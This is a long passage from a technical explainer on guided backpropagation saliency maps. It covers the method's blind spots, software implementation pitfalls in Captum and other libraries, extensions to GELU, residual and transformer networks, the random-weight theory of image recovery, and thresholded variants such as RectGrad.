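A guided map therefore depends on both the function a network computes and how the network computes it. Two classifiers can have different guided maps for the same photograph even if they respond to the same pixels. Whether this is a fault depends on the question being asked. Sarpong and Commey describe choosing an attribution method as choosing which axioms to retain. Someone studying how a particular network is wired may not need implementation invariance, but someone who wants to know what a classifier's decision depends on does.

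### When suppressing evidence is unnecessary

The argument for the method is that someone who wants to know only what excites a unit does not need the pixels that inhibit it. *M3d-CAM* (2020), which describes a software library for drawing such maps from three-dimensional medical scans, repeats this argument to explain why the method discards negative gradients.

Even for that question, the defence assumes that exciting evidence reaches the unit through positive signals, and it need not. Another network from Shrikumar and colleagues computes

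$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - i_1 - i_2).$$

The paper uses this network to illustrate saturation, since $y$ stays at 1 once the inputs add up to more than 1. Below that point, at (0.3, 0.3) for example, $y$ equals $i_1 + i_2$, so each input raises it with a slope of 1. The inputs do this by reducing the activation of a unit that lowers the output. The gradient arriving at that unit is −1, which the guided rule sets to zero, so the map is (0, 0). Guided backpropagation therefore misses evidence that raises the output by reducing a suppressing unit's activation.

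A second problem remains even without ReLUs. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) groups guided backpropagation with methods that try to show the "signal", the component of the data that caused the activation, and notes that for a linear model the method reduces to the gradient. But the gradient of a linear model is its weights, which need not match the signal. Suppose $x_1$ contains a signal plus some background brightness, and $x_2$ contains only the background. A unit recovers the signal by computing $x_1 - x_2$. Its weights are (1, −1), so the guided map gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ values of equal magnitude, although $x_2$ contains none of the signal.

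The defence is weakest when the question is why a network chose one class over another. Shrikumar and colleagues tried to turn one handwritten digit into another by erasing pixels, using a network that classified 99.2% of test digits correctly. For each pixel, they subtracted its importance for the target class from its importance for the original class, then erased up to 157 of the highest-ranking pixels, or 20% of the image. Turning an 8 into a 3, for example, requires finding the strokes on the left, which count for 8 and against 3. Guided backpropagation did poorly at this over 1,000 images, which Shrikumar and colleagues suggest is perhaps because it discards negative gradients. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) argue more generally, in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, that maps from methods that propagate only positive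 gradients reflect visually salient parts of the input but no longer explain the prediction.

Suppressing evidence for $S$ is exciting evidence for $-S$, so a second map drawn for $-S$ can recover what the first leaves out. With a single layer of ReLUs, subtracting the second map from the first gives the true gradient. For the small network at (1, 1), the guided maps of $S$ and $-S$ are (6, −3) and (2, 2), and their difference is the gradient, (4, −5). With more layers, this generally fails. For $f$ at (3, 1), the backward pass for $-f$ starts with −1, which the outer ReLU blocks, so the second map is blank and $x_2$ is still missing.

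## Computing the map in software and in networks without plain ReLUs

The guided rule acts on ReLUs, so a program that draws guided maps has to find every ReLU in the network and change its backward step. The rest is an ordinary gradient calculation, so the method takes only a few lines of code. It doesn't work as intended when a network contains ReLUs that the program can't find or uses other activation functions.

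### One altered backward pass

Frameworks such as PyTorch compute gradients automatically. They also let a programmer attach a hook to a layer. A hook is a small function that runs whenever the backward signal passes through the layer, and it can replace that signal. In outline:

```
for each ReLU module in the network:
    attach a hook that replaces the signal g leaving it by max(g, 0)

ask the framework to keep the gradient for the image
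scores = network(image)                      # one forward pass
start  = 1 for the chosen class, 0 elsewhere
send start backward from scores              # one backward pass
map    = the gradient stored with the image
remove the hooks
```

Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, works in this way. PyTorch has already applied the forward mask when Captum's hook runs, so the hook only needs to set negative values to zero. Captum's deconvnet uses the same code with one setting changed, so that the hook rectifies the signal from the layer above as it was before PyTorch applied the mask.

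Guided backpropagation takes about as much compute as one gradient, since the hooks add only one comparison per ReLU unit. According to Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, Integrated Gradients needs a forward and a backward pass for every step along its path. With 50 steps, it takes about 50 times as much compute.

### Choosing the score

The user has to choose which number the backward pass starts from. Captum uses whatever the network returns, so if the network ends in a softmax, the backward pass starts from a probability. The example in Captum's documentation is a classifier that returns probabilities, whereas Nie and colleagues used logits.

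In a guided map, this choice affects which units survive the first rectification. Let $w_{jc}$ be the weight from unit $j$ in the last hidden layer to the logit of class $c$. Starting from the logit, the signal at that unit is $w_{jc}$. Starting from the probability, it is

$$P_c\Big(w_{jc} - \sum_k P_k\, w_{jk}\Big).$$

The logit version keeps active units with a positive weight to the class. The probability version keeps active units whose weight to the class exceeds the probability-weighted average of their weights to all classes. Suppose an active unit has a weight of 2 to "tabby cat" and 3 to "tiger cat", and the network gives each class a probability of 0.5. If the backward pass starts from the tabby logit, the unit receives a gradient of 2 and passes it back. If the backward pass starts from the tabby probability, the unit receives 0.5·(2 − 2.5) = −0.25, which the rule blocks.

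As with the plain gradient, the probability version gives a very weak signal when the class probability is close to 1. At $P_c = 0.9999$, the backward signal at the chosen logit is about 0.0001 instead of 1.

For classifiers, people usually compute the map for the class with the highest score, as *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* does with its four possible orientations. Captum has a separate version of the method for studying hidden units, which starts from a chosen unit in a chosen layer.

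### From numbers to a picture

For a colour photograph, Captum returns three signed numbers per pixel, one for each channel. The displayed map usually has only one brightness value per pixel, and libraries differ in how they reduce the three numbers to one. MindSpore, a deep-learning framework, returns a map already reduced to a single channel.

Captum's display function adds the three channels and then, by default, takes the absolute value. A pixel with the values 4, −1 and −3 in red, green and blue looks blank (almost white on the default blue colour scale) because the values add up to 0. Taking the largest absolute value, as Simonyan and colleagues did for gradient maps, gives 4, and adding the absolute values gives 8. Summing the signed values can hide pixels where the map has opposite signs in different colours, a pattern produced by filters sensitive to colour contrast.

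How a display handles signs also changes how edges look, because the two sides of an edge have opposite signs in a guided map. Both sides appear if the display uses absolute values, but only one appears if it keeps just the positive values. The guided backpropagation *Appendix* to a set of online course notes keeps the signs by drawing values near the average as mid-grey, higher values lighter and lower ones darker. By default, one display class in TruLens' *Visualization Methods* blurs the map and keeps only positive values. The blur removes much of the fine detail that people choose guided backpropagation for.

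Finally, the program has to fit the values into the range a screen can show. Zennit's documentation page *Visualizing Results* notes that this step can greatly change how interpretable a heatmap is. If a map runs from −1 to 3 and the program stretches that range from black to white, zero appears dark grey, a quarter of the way up. In a map that runs from −3 to 3, zero appears mid-grey. A scale that is symmetric around zero shows zero as mid-grey in every map.

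Captum's default scaling also clips the highest values. It sorts the values, adds them up from the smallest, and sets the top of the colour scale at the value where the running total reaches 98% of the sum. The 98% is a share of the total attribution, not of the number of pixels, so a single pixel can change the colour of all the others. Suppose 99 pixels have the value 1 and one has the value 2. The running total reaches 98% among the ones, so all 100 pixels get the same colour. If the last pixel has the value 3 instead, the top of the scale is 3, and the other pixels are only a third of the way up.

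Scaling of this kind hides the overall size of the values, so two maps with the same pattern look identical even if one is a thousand times weaker. This matters when comparing classes. Nie and colleagues approximate the guided map of a trained VGG-16 as a single picture, common to all classes, multiplied by a number that depends on the class, and normalising the map divides that number out. Normalising also hides how weak the signal from a confident softmax is. Captum prints a warning that the picture may mislead if the value it divides by is below 0.00001, but it still draws the picture at full contrast. Comparing the strength of two maps therefore requires a common scale or their unscaled magnitudes.

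### ReLUs that the software misses

In PyTorch, a ReLU can be a module, which is an object listed among the network's parts, or a function called during the forward pass. Both compute max(0, t), but Captum attaches hooks only to ReLU modules, so the signal follows the true gradient at a ReLU called as a function. Captum's documentation warns about this for guided backpropagation and, on its *Guided GradCAM* page, for Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided map by a coarse class heatmap. Captum's *FAQ* says guided backpropagation does not support models compiled with PyTorch's JIT compiler, because they do not yet allow hooks.

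Captum's code does not check whether it has found any ReLUs. It prints a message that it is setting hooks on ReLU activations and then computes the gradient, even if it found none. If every ReLU in a network is a function call, the user therefore gets the plain gradient with no error message. If only some are function calls, the result is neither the plain gradient map nor the guided map.

The effect of using one ReLU module at several layers is less clear. A user asked about this in the PyTorch forum thread *Guided backprop*, but the only reply came from someone with the same problem. Captum's documentation warns against reused modules for DeepLift, not for guided backpropagation. Since the guided hook doesn't use information from earlier calls, reuse should be harmless as long as the hook runs on every call. Reuse does matter if the user wants to explain a unit inside the reused module,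 because Captum then generally uses only the module's last call.

MONAI, a medical imaging library, temporarily replaces modules whose name matches "relu" with a custom version. Because it searches by name, it can presumably miss a ReLU named "act" or one that has only a number for a name.

Some failures raise an error and so are easier to notice. In the forum thread *Getting this warning; Output 0 of BackwardHookFunctionBackward is a view*, users of a residual network got an error because its ReLUs overwrote their input in memory, which clashed with the hooks. One of them, who was using Captum's Guided Grad-CAM, turned off overwriting for every ReLU.

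Hooks can fail without raising an error, so it helps to compute the plain gradient as well. In a deep network, if it is identical to the guided backpropagation map, the hooks almost certainly did nothing. This does not catch a partial failure, so the user should also compare the number of hooked ReLUs with the number in the architecture. The code can be tested on the network $S = 3\max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2) - 2\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1). A correct program returns (6, −3), and one that has missed the ReLUs returns the plain gradient, (4, −5).

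### Smooth activations

Many recent networks don't use ReLU. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the norm in modern designs. Of the networks it tests, ViT-Base and DeiT3 use GELU, EVA-02 and EfficientNet use SiLU, and MobileNetV4 still uses ReLU in some stages. Captum has no ReLU modules to hook in a network that uses only GELU or SiLU, so it returns the plain gradient.

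GELU is $y\,\Phi(y)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. SiLU, also called Swish, replaces $\Phi$ with the sigmoid. Both resemble ReLU for large positive and large negative inputs, but they dip below zero for moderately negative ones. For example, a GELU unit with a pre-activation of −1 outputs −0.159. Its slope there is −0.083, so a small increase in the pre-activation lowers the output.

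The guided rule assumes that a unit is either on or off and that its slope is 1 or 0. Without this assumption, there are several ways to extend it. The five guided versions in the table are identical at a ReLU, but differ at this GELU unit:

| Rule at a GELU unit with pre-activation −1 | Incoming signal 1 | Incoming signal −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: multiply by the slope | −0.083 | 0.083 |
| Guided: rectify, then multiply by the slope | −0.083 | 0 |
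| Guided: multiply by the slope, then rectify | 0 | 0.083 |
| Guided: pass only if pre-activation and signal are positive | 0 | 0 |
| Guided: rectify, then multiply by Φ(y) | 0.159 | 0 |
| Guided: pass only if output times signal is positive | 0 | −1 |

If a programmer attached Captum's hook to GELU modules unchanged, it would multiply the signal from above by the slope and then rectify the result. At this unit, it would block a positive signal and pass a negative one. That rule makes sense for studying the effect of a small change in the pre-activation, but it goes against Springenberg and colleagues' reason for blocking negative signals, which was to leave out units that lower the target.

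The last version in the table comes from *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), which proves that this version is equivalent to guided backpropagation in ReLU networks. At a GELU unit with a negative output, this version passes only negative signals.

Multiplying the rectified signal by $\Phi(y)$ is perhaps the closest analogue of the original rule, because it never reverses a sign and it reduces the signal from units that are mostly off. But the usual explanation of the map still does not apply. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* points out that describing features as activated or depressed relies on ReLU outputs being positive or zero, and does not work for activations that can take either sign.

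Several recent methods use a gate of this kind without the backward rectification. *DAVE* (2026), an attribution method for vision transformers, writes GELU and Swish as the input multiplied by a smooth gate. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the slope in the backward pass with the gate $\Phi(y/\tau)$ for both ReLU and GELU. A larger $\tau$ makes the gate less steep, so units just below zero pass more of the signal. The gate softens the forward mask but scales positive and negative backward signals alike.

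### Residual connections

A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so part of the signal skips those layers. In ResNet-50, a ReLU follows each of these additions. The guided rule applies unchanged, but the skip connections affect what it blocks.

In the backward pass, the ReLU after the addition rectifies the signal. One copy of the result goes back along the skip connection and another goes back through the layers of the block. The two signals add up at the block's input, where the previous block's ReLU rectifies the sum. Suppose the skip connection delivers 1 to a unit there and the layers deliver −0.4. The sum is 0.6, which passes if the unit was on. Without the skip connection, the rule would have blocked the −0.4. The signal from a plain skip connection is never negative, so more of the layers' negative influence reaches the map by reducing positive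 values.

Nie and colleagues drew guided maps for ResNet-50 with random and with trained weights. The maps broadly resembled those of VGG-16 but also had grid-like textures. They conjectured that the skip connections caused the textures, and left the analysis to future work.

A more specific possible cause is the way ResNet-50 shrinks its feature maps. Where their width and height halve, the skip connection contains a 1-by-1 convolution of stride 2, which reads only one position in each 2-by-2 patch. In the backward pass, it sends the signal to that position and zero to the other three, so the signal already forms a grid pattern. This would fit the conjecture, but testing it would require changing the strides while keeping the skip connections.

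### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. In each block, a step called attention updates every patch with a weighted average of information from all patches, with weights computed from the image. A small dense network, usually with GELU, then processes each patch separately. Skip connections add each step's input to its output, usually with no activation function after the addition.

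Even with an agreed rule for GELU, guided backpropagation would act on only part of a standard vision transformer. The backward signal can bypass every GELU through the skip connections and attention steps, where nothing would remove its negative values. In VGG-16, every path from a logit to a pixel passes through all 15 ReLU layers. The transformer's guided map would therefore probably be closer to a plain gradient map than VGG-16's is, although this would have to be measured.

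The guided rule also doesn't specify how to handle attention, where the image affects the output both through the information being averaged and through the weights of the average, which are computed from queries and keys. Two attribution methods, *Playing the network backward* (2026) and *HiLRP* (2026), treat these weights as constants in the backward pass, so no signal passes through the queries and keys. At GELU, *Playing the network backward* holds the gate constant, while *HiLRP* passes relevance through unchanged. Both methods belong to the tradition of layer-wise relevance propagation, and neither applies the guided sign test at GELU.

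Little or no published work seems to extend guided backpropagation itself to vision transformers. Recent theory still treats it as a ReLU method. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), for example, defines it as a mask at the ReLU layer and groups it with the $z^+$ rule as a method that filters out negative relevance. Some recent applications also use networks that suit the method, such as the classifier in *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*, which has three convolutional blocks that each end in a ReLU.

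## Why discarding negative signals gives a sharp picture

The guided rule discards part of the gradient, yet its maps look much more like the input photograph than gradient maps do. In a gradient map, positive and negative contributions largely cancel, and the small remainder varies quickly from pixel to pixel and from image to image. Dropping the negative signals prevents much of this cancellation. In a network with random weights, the remaining terms add up to an approximate copy of the input.

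### Noise in the gradient map

The gradient at a pixel is a sum over all active paths from that pixel to the score. Suppose there are 10,000 such paths, and each contributes +1 or −1 at random. The sum is typically about 100 in size, with a random sign. If a different image activates a different set of 10,000 paths, the sum may have the opposite sign. The positive contributions alone add up to about 5,000, give or take 50, for almost any set of paths.

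Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, calculated how strongly the gradients for two different inputs are correlated when the weights are random. They assumed that each input activates half the units in each layer and that any two inputs have a quarter of the units active in common. A unit that is active for the first input therefore has a one-half chance of being active for the second. Over $L$ layers, the two inputs share a fraction $1/2^L$ of their active paths. Different paths have uncorrelated weights, so the correlation between the two gradients is also $1/2^L$. For 15 ReLU layers, as in VGG-16, that is 1/32,768.

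"The Shattered Gradients Problem" demonstrated the effect with a network that turns one number into another, with 200 units in each hidden layer. It plotted the network's derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives, whereas in a 24-layer network it resembled white noise. Skip connections slow this loss of structure. The correlation between derivatives at different inputs falls as $(3/4)^L$ in a plain residual network of depth $L$, but only as $1/\sqrt{L}$ with batch normalisation, which rescales the activations. Convolutional networks of up to 50 layers showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10 photographs.

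This analysis applies to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected the effect to weaken as a network learns. It also compares gradients across inputs, whereas a saliency map shows how one gradient varies across pixels. In a random network, the same cancellation causes both kinds of variation, because neighbouring pixels affect the score through different weights.

There is some evidence of rapid variation in trained networks too. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, added random changes to a photograph that were too small for a person to see. They then followed the derivative at one pixel along a straight line from the original to the altered image. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivative fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest value in the map. They conjectured that much of the noise in gradient maps is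 local variation of this kind, with no real meaning. Their remedy is to average the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x+\varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually worked best, and averaging more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The averaged maps looked more coherent, which fits the conjecture, but Smilkov and colleagues noted that the improvement could have other causes, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

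*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* proposes instead that the noise arises because irrelevant features pass through the network's ReLUs. In its main experiment, every CIFAR-10 training image had the same 10-by-10 block of random pixels pasted into its upper left corner. The block carried no information about the class, and the trained network was about as accurate as before, but its gradient maps were not zero there. The paper concludes that gradient maps can be untruthful. This does not quite follow, because the gradient measures how the score would respond if the block changed. The block never changed during training, so the network was not trained to ignore such changes and may really be sensitive to them.

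A second experiment used 100 images with hand-drawn object masks. Blocking activations on the object reduced the correct class's lead more than blocking activations in the background did. Yet when the researchers looked at the feature maps, the filters seemed to pass background features about as readily as object features, though the researchers did not measure how often this happened. In another network, Inception V4, noise in the background was weak in the upper layers and grew as the signal moved down towards the pixels.

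These accounts are compatible, but none of them establishes how much of the noise is informative. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or results from limitations of the attribution method.

### What random filters do to a patch

Nie and colleagues explained why guided maps are sharp by studying a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so anything recognisable in its maps must come from the input image, the architecture and the backward rule.

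Their network has an input image, one convolutional layer with $N$ filters and a ReLU, and a dense layer that produces the class scores. Consider one patch $y$ of the image, written as a list of $p$ pixel values. Filter $i$ has weights $w_i$, and its unit at this patch has a weight $v_i$ to the chosen logit. The backward pass delivers to the patch the sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(v_i)\, w_i\, \mathbb{1}[w_i\cdot y>0],$$

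where $h(v)=v$ for the gradient and $h(v)=\max(0,v)$ for guided backpropagation. The deconvnet also uses $\max(0,v)$ but drops the condition on $w_i\cdot y$.

In a two-pixel example, the patch points along the horizontal axis, and eight filters of length 1 point in evenly spaced directions, at ±22.5°, ±67.5°, ±112.5° and ±157.5° to it. The forward mask removes the last four, which point away from the patch. The remaining filters have top weights of 1 (at 22.5° and −67.5°) and −1 (at −22.5° and 67.5°). The gradient adds the two filters with positive weights and subtracts the two with negative weights, which gives (0, −1.08), at right angles to the patch. Guided backpropagation keeps only the two with positive weights. Their sum is (1.31, −0.54), which is 22.5° from the direction of the patch.

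Every active filter $w_i$ points at least partly towards the patch $y$, because its pre-activation $w_i\cdot y$ is positive. In the gradient, a negative top weight reverses its filter, so about half of the active filters point away from the patch. The guided rule removes those reversed filters. When the remaining filters are summed, their components towards the patch add up, while the components perpendicular to it vary at random and tend to cancel.

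Nie and colleagues made this precise for weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. Write $u = y/\lVert y\rVert$ for the direction of the patch, and split a filter into a part along $u$ and a part perpendicular to it:

$$w = a\,u + w_\perp .$$

For such weights, $a$ is itself normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$, and it is independent of $w_\perp$. The unit is on exactly when $a>0$, so knowing that it is on reveals nothing about $w_\perp$, whose average remains zero. The average contribution of the filter is therefore

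$$\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbb 1[w\cdot y>0]\big] = u\int_0^\infty \frac{a}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,c}\,e^{-a^2/2c^2}\,da = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

The same integral gives the average of the rectified top weight, $\mathbb E[\max(0,v)] = c/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The top weight is independent of the filter, so the two averages multiply, and $N$ filters together return

$$\frac{N c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

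on average. The patch adds up in the guided map whichever logit starts the backward pass. The other two rules each lack one of the two factors:

| Rule | Average top factor | Average filter factor | Average contribution per filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,u$ | 0 |
| Deconvnet | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$ | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$ | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,u$ | $\frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,u$ |

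The gradient's forward mask selects filters that resemble the patch, but the top weights average to zero. The deconvnet without pooling has a positive top factor, but nothing selects filters that resemble the patch. Both maps are approximately Gaussian noise when $N$ is large.

Nie and colleagues thank Leon Sixt for pointing out an error in their proof of the guided result. The printed proof also places inactive filters on the plane perpendicular to the patch, when they should contribute exactly zero. This changes the variances in the paper's appendix but not the average, so it doesn't affect the theorem.

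### A normalised copy of the image

Guided backpropagation returns each patch divided by its length. Nie and colleagues assume that all patches are equally long and ignore the border of the image, where fewer patches overlap. The patches then add up to the original image multiplied by a constant. Real patches differ in length, so the map is closer to an image with its local brightness evened out.

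A row of six pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 shows the effect. If each patch contains two neighbouring pixels, the patches (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) both return (0.71, 0.71). The patch across the edge, (1, 0.5), returns (0.89, 0.45). Adding the returned values at each of the four middle pixels gives 1.41, 1.60, 1.15 and 1.41. The bright and dark areas have the same value, and only the edge stands out. Even a network with random filters can therefore emphasise edges.

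Many programs subtract the average colour from an image before giving it to the network. Areas slightly lighter and slightly darker than average then come back with opposite signs but at full strength, so the division also amplifies faint variations in a nearly uniform area. This may partly explain why guided backpropagation often failed on objects against a uniform background when Smilkov and colleagues tested it in trained networks on a random sample of 200 images. It still gave the sharpest maps of the four methods they compared.

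### Why the filters have to be small

A recognisable picture requires an average that points along the patch, and the $N$ filters must also add up to something clearly larger than the noise around that average.

The noise in any one direction perpendicular to the patch follows from the same assumptions. The rectified top weight has an average square of $c^2/2$. The filter's weight in that direction has an average square of $c^2$, and the unit is on half of the time. One filter therefore contributes a variance of

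$$\frac{c^2}{2}\cdot c^2\cdot\frac12 = \frac{c^4}{4}.$$

With $N$ filters, the standard deviation in each direction is $\sqrt N\,c^2/2$. The patch has $p$ directions in total, and the noise along the patch itself is nearly as large as in the others, so the overall length of the noise is about $\sqrt{Np}\,c^2/2$. Dividing the length of the signal by this gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\frac{N c^2/2\pi}{\sqrt{Np}\;c^2/2} = \frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac Np}.$$

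The scale of the weights cancels out, so the ratio depends on how many filters there are for each number in the patch. It tends to be higher for convolutional layers because their filters are small. For 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and three colours, $p$, the count of numbers in the patch, is 147 and the ratio is about 0.42. For a dense layer with 4,096 units on a 224-by-224 colour image, $p$ is 150,528 and the ratio is about 0.05.

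Overlapping patches improve the ratio further. With 7-by-7 filters and a stride of 2, each pixel lies in about 12 patches. Each patch passes the pixel through a different entry of the filters, so the noise from the different patches is nearly uncorrelated. The image content adds up 12-fold while the noise grows only about 3.5-fold. The table gives the ratio before and after this averaging, assuming that the patches have equal lengths:

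| Random first layer | Filters or units | Numbers per patch | Ratio in one patch | Patches per pixel | Ratio after overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 filters, stride 2 | 256 | 147 | 0.42 | about 12 | 1.5 |
| 7×7 filters, stride 2 | 64 | 147 | 0.21 | about 12 | 0.7 |
| VGG-16, 3×3 filters | 64 | 27 | 0.49 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Dense, 224×224 image | 4,096 | 150,528 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Dense, 64×64 image | 70,000 | 12,288 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.8 |

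A ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.83 between the map and the image, where 1 means identical up to scale and 0 means unrelated. A ratio of 0.05 gives a similarity of 0.05. On the full-size image, a dense layer would need 262,144 units to reach even the 0.42 of a single patch. That layer would have about 39 billion weights, compared with 37,632 in the convolutional layer.

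Nie and colleagues give an upper bound with the same dependence on $p$. Keeping the error in the average filter below $\epsilon$ takes at most on the order of $p/\epsilon^2$ filters. For 3-by-3 colour filters and an error of 0.1, they estimate that no more than about a thousand are needed.

Their experiments match the prediction. They used the gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation to draw maps for a photograph of a tabby cat, in a random convolutional network with 256 filters and a random dense network with 4,096 hidden units. Only guided backpropagation in the convolutional network produced a recognisable cat. Every other combination of method and network produced noise.

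They then varied the size of the hidden layer. The guided maps became clearer as they added filters to the convolutional network or units to the dense one. For the dense network, they had to shrink the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels to keep the computation manageable. Even with 70,000 units, the dense network's map looked worse than that of the convolutional network with 64 filters.

The formula does not fully explain this last comparison, because it gives the two networks similar ratios, about 0.8 and 0.7. Image size probably accounts for some of the difference. The convolutional map has about 12 times as many pixels, and the eye averages over neighbouring pixels, so the same noise per pixel looks weaker in the larger map. Nie and colleagues judged all of these maps by eye and did not report a similarity score.

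### How max-pooling helps the deconvnet

The deconvnet lacks a forward mask, but max-pooling can partly take its place. The largest value in a pooling window is zero only if every unit in the window is off. If the four units in a 2-by-2 window were independent and each were on half of the time, at least one would be on in 15 cases out of 16. Neighbouring patches overlap, so the units are not independent and the true share is lower, but the unit that pooling selects is still usually on.

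The max-pooling switches send the deconvnet's backward signal to the unit with the largest activation in each pooling region. That unit's filter tends to resemble the patch, so the average filter factor is no longer zero. The rectified top weight is also positive on average, so the patch adds up much as it does in guided backpropagation. Pooling makes no important difference to the gradient, because the top weights still average to zero.

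Nie and colleagues go further and treat "selected by pooling" as nearly equivalent to "on". This is a loose approximation, because a 2-by-2 window contains two active units on average and pooling passes the signal to only one of them. They acknowledge that pooling can skip units that are on and select units that are off, and that the deconvnet therefore never recovers the input perfectly, however many filters the network has. They suggest this might explain the texture-like patterns in deconvnet pictures.

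Adding a max-pooling layer to the random convolutional network changed the deconvnet's map from noise to a recognisable cat, but had little effect on the guided and gradient maps. This fits what Springenberg and colleagues saw in a trained network, where only the deconvnet needed switches.

### Deeper networks and other random weights

In a VGG-16 with all weights random, the guided and deconvnet maps both reproduced fine details of the photograph, while the gradient map was noise. To extend their derivation to deep networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the signal arriving at the first ReLU layer from above is approximately normal with mean zero, so it can replace the top weights $v_i$ in the derivation.

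Their argument neglects each weight's effect on whether its unit is on. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* objects that after one rectified layer, the backward signal and the activations are no longer independent. This follows from the derivation for a single patch, in which the guided rule returns a noisy copy of the patch. In an upper layer, the patch consists of activations from the layer below, so strongly active units tend to receive larger signals than weakly active ones.

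This dependence helps recover the layer's input. The paper proves that a signal proportional to the activations gives a closer copy of that input than a signal unrelated to them. The proof assumes that the weight vectors of different units are perpendicular and equally long, which is approximately true of random vectors with many entries. In a test on VGG-16, the researchers applied the guided rule in the top layers and the ordinary gradient rule below, then moved the boundary down. The cosine similarity between map and image rose as more layers used the guided rule, and it was higher with random weights than with trained ones.

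The same paper shows that the weights do not have to be normally distributed. The argument for one patch needs only a distribution that favours no direction, because a filter is then as likely as the same filter with its perpendicular part $w_\perp$ reversed. The researchers found that weights drawn uniformly from a ring, which also favours no direction, gave similar results to normal weights. Drawing each entry uniformly between −1 and 1 does favour some directions, and these weights recovered the image much less well.

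The ring is a weak test because random normal vectors with many entries have nearly equal lengths, so they almost lie on a ring anyway. The poor result for uniform weights is harder to explain. A filter's pre-activation in VGG-16 is a sum of at least 27 terms, and with uniform weights this sum is usually close to normal. The average active filter should then point in nearly the same direction as the patch, so some other part of the set-up may have contributed to the drop.

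### Raising the threshold

Guided backpropagation passes a signal if it is greater than zero. Some later methods raise this threshold in order to keep only the strongest signals. The best known is RectGrad, which *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* introduces as its remedy for noise. Let $h$ be a unit's output in the forward pass and $R$ the backward signal arriving at it. RectGrad passes down

$$T = R\cdot\mathbb 1[\,hR>\tau\,].$$

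At the input, the method multiplies the map by the image and keeps only positive values. With $\tau=0$, this is the guided rule. In practice, $\tau$ is a percentile $q$ of the products $hR$ in each layer, so some of the signal always remains.

The product of a unit's value and its signal estimates how much the unit contributes to the output, whereas the signal alone measures only how sensitive the output is to the unit. The paper's example is the function $a_1 + 10a_2 - 100a_3 + 1000a_4$ at (3, 2, 1, 0). A threshold on the signal alone selects $a_4$, which has the largest weight but contributes nothing because its value is 0. The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so RectGrad selects $a_2$, which has the largest product.

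The researchers tried different percentiles on ImageNet photographs of a cabbage butterfly. At $q=0$, where nearly every signal passes, the maps were incomprehensible. They became much clearer as $q$ rose to 20, then stayed the same up to 80. This is probably because most units are off, so most products are zero and the threshold is close to zero throughout this range. Between 80 and 90, the maps showed the butterfly along with nearby flowers or grass. Above 95, they showed mainly the spots on its wing.

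For most comparisons, the researchers used $q=98$, which passes only the top 2% of units in each layer. At this setting, artificial activations at the image border can displace real ones, so the researchers also blocked the signal there. On CIFAR-10, RectGrad placed less of its map on the background than the other methods did. It also placed little on the uninformative block in the corner, where guided backpropagation still placed a noticeable amount. For a fair comparison, the researchers thresholded the other methods' finished maps to make them similarly sparse.

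*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* claims that RectGrad avoids the image recovery that Nie and colleagues proved for guided backpropagation. Its reasons are that the product $hR$ is not normally distributed and that the threshold varies from layer to layer. Neither reason rules out image recovery in a random network. Whether a signal passes depends only on $v$ and on the filter's component $a$ along the patch, so the perpendicular part $w_\perp$ still averages to zero. Every filter that passes a signal has a positive $a$ and a positive $v$, so the average contribution still points along the patch. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* also proves this for a wider class of rules.

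The higher threshold weakens the copy because fewer filters contribute to it. If the patches have equal lengths, passing only the top 2% of units lowers the signal-to-noise ratio of one random layer by about a third compared with guided backpropagation. The final multiplication by the image then puts some of the image's detail back into the map, regardless of what the network computed.

Dong, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Region-Aware CAM*, use a simpler variant to find defects on industrial surfaces. Their filtering-guided backpropagation keeps the forward mask and raises the threshold on the signal itself:

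$$T = R\cdot\mathbb 1[h>0]\cdot\mathbb 1[R>\delta].$$

The threshold $\delta$ is a percentile of the positive values in each feature map. The rationale is that small gradients more often belong to background noise than to a defect. The threshold applies only to the signal, but the forward mask blocks $a_4$ and so prevents the mistake in the RectGrad example. The rule can still keep a barely active unit with a large signal while discarding a strongly active unit with a moderate one.

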